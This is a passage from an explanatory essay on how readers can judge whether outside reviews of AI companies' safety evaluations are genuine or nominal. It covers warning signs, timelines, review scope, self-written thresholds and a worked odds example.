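| The company names its experts but not their objections | They had none, or wanted privacy | The log, or a statement from the experts themselves |
| The people under assessment wrote the thresholds | Nobody else knew the test well enough | A dated record showing that an outsider approved the thresholds before the run |
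| The company asked for edits before publication | It found factual errors or hazardous details | A list of the edits, and the reviewer's word on whether they affected the conclusions |

Dates are the easiest of these to publish, and companies have little reason to keep them secret. Reuel and colleagues include a field for the timeline from the evaluation run to release and for who received the results at each stage. McCaslin and colleagues ask how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. If outside experts received a 200-page assessment two days before the launch, they had little chance to change it.

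A review with a narrow scope does no harm if the scope is clear to everyone. METR stated that its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests did not cover whether to release the models. The review was therefore genuine for the questions it did cover, and it would become nominal only if somebody cited it as approval of the release.

The sign about thresholds will appear often, because a company usually knows its own tests best. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even when the company writes the thresholds, it helps a good deal if an outsider can reject them before the run and the company can't change them afterwards without saying so.

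Some signs are much stronger evidence of a nominal review than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies ask for edits in 60% of real reviews and 80% of nominal ones. Such a request then multiplies the odds that a review was nominal by 80/60, or about 1.3. If the scope leaves out the main claim in 10% of real reviews and 60% of nominal ones, that sign multiplies the odds by six. Starting from even odds, the first sign alone raises the probability from 50% to 57%, and the second alone raises it to 86%. Multiplying the two factors would probably overstate the evidence, because a company that restricts its reviewers in one way is likely to restrict them in others.

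A reader who can contact a named reviewer should ask which recommendation the company turned down. A reviewer who examined the evaluation closely will usually remember one. If a confidentiality agreement prevents an answer, the reader at least learns that the reviewer isn't free to warn outsiders about problems with the evaluation.

When nobody will supply the missing facts, the reader should treat the evaluation as unchecked by outsiders. The result may still be right, but if the technicians named in the protocol company's announcement never saw the answer key or the model's replies, the laboratory manager has only the company's word that 246 of the 300 answers were correct.
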